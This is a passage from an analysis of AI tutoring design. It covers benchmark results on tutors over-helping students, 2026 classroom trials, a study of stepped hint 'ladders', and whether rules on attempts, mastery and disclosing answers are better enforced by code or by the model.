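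The human figures are not a fair measure of good teaching, because the teachers looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. Newer versions of the models have also been released since. But the prompt had a large and consistent effect. Every model helped too much and rarely challenged the student when it was told only to tutor well.

The scores with the detailed prompt probably overstate the models' ability. That prompt described the trade-off that the benchmark scores, and the benchmark did not penalise a tutor for both supporting and challenging the student in the same three turns. Claude Opus 4.8's score for challenging students rose from 21% to 83%, but the difference between its moves in the two kinds of moment hardly changed. It may have asked for explanations more often in both. The scoring model was also Claude Opus 4.8, and in validation it found only 55% of the challenges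 that teachers had described. The teachers themselves were unanimous about whether a moment called for a challenge only 63% of the time.

The benchmark is most relevant to a blanket rule against giving answers in the moments that called for harder thinking. Once a student has solved 3x + 5 = 20, there is no answer left to withhold. A good tutor might then ask why subtracting 5 from both sides is allowed, or set 3x − 5 = 20 as the next problem. The rule allows both but doesn't prompt the tutor to do either, so a tutor could follow it perfectly without ever challenging a student.

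Some of the moments that called for support can be recognised only by reading what the student wrote. In one case that a teacher marked, the student's answer was right but the reasoning was confused. A controller that receives only the answer, x = 5, would record a success, while a language model could detect the confusion in the chat.

The benchmark supports a limit on how much tutors help, with judgement about what to do within that limit. It does not imply that tutors should give more answers, because the teachers counted giving away answers or key steps as helping too much.

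### The 2026 trials

The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford brief from August 2026, says that published research on AI tutoring lags behind its use. That year's randomised trials had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to the gains without the tutor, which students seldom used.

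*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Maryland in which Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their classes, while the others taught the same courses without it. Liu and colleagues found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

These trials tested whole products in very different settings, so they can't show whether code outside the model would have changed the results. The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues can't show this either, because a program outside the chatbot selected the practice problems for both groups.

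For hints, the closest test is by Hou and colleagues. Each of 131 adults did three short Python tasks with three different tutors, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a randomly assigned order. The first tutor answered questions and wrote code on request. The second only asked questions until the learner gave up or stayed stuck for a set number of rounds. The third gave help in steps, controlled mostly by ordinary code. It began with a question, moved to a specific hint and then a parallel example, and finally made the one decision in question for the learner. It returned to the first step whenever the learner used the help.

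| | Answers on request | Only asks | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the tutor put a plan or code in the workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave up the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

Learners put as much effort into planning with the ladder as with the tutor that only asked questions, and they were less frustrated. The last two rows show that the ladder rarely gave the full answer at once but, piece by piece, wrote more code per session than the tutor that answered on request.

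Hou and colleagues did not test what people could do afterwards, and they analysed only those who finished all three tasks. The tutors differed in their instructions as well as their code. To isolate the controller's effect, researchers would need to give two groups the same ladder, as a prompt for one group and enforced by code for the other, and then test both groups without the tutor. None of the trials described here did that.

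The ladder's code also relied on the model to help judge whether a learner had used a hint. It tried fixed patterns first, then asked the model for a one-word judgement, and fell back on the length of the message if the result was unclear. Length was a poor guide. When learners had written about a different decision from the one under discussion, the tutor later had to settle 65% of the open decisions itself, compared with 30% after a full explanation and 20% after a bare claim to be fine. The 65% figure rests on only 20 decisions, but the pattern is plausible, since a student who writes three careful lines about dividing by 3 when the tutor asked about the 5 still needs help with the 5. A language model can probably detect this mismatch more reliably than a list of patterns can.

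### A choice for each rule

The attempt rule belongs in code because checking the log takes almost no computation. A model reading the chat could still recognise a student who has no idea how to begin and request an exception. The controller could then allow one prepared example of an easier equation, such as x + 2 = 6, and record the exception. A student who talked the model into making the request would gain only that example.

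The mastery rule should also stay in code, with a logged override for teachers. Its decisions affect weeks of work, and a model that decides from conversation alone may mistake a student's confidence for knowledge. The model's assessment is more useful as a reason to check further before moving a student on. If a student's mastery estimate has passed 0.95 but the student explains the steps badly, the controller can set another problem, such as 3x − 5 = 20, before it opens the next topic.

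For ordinary practice, a school should enforce the disclosure rule mainly by choosing a suitable model and giving it precise instructions. In Kadir's test, a model with only a tutoring prompt leaked in 19 of 599 replies and stayed helpful, while the strict gate replaced nearly every reply. A school can accept a few leaks in homework if it samples the replies and blocks any request that repeatedly causes leaks. In an exam, one leak can spoil a mark, so the controller should send only text that a teacher has approved.
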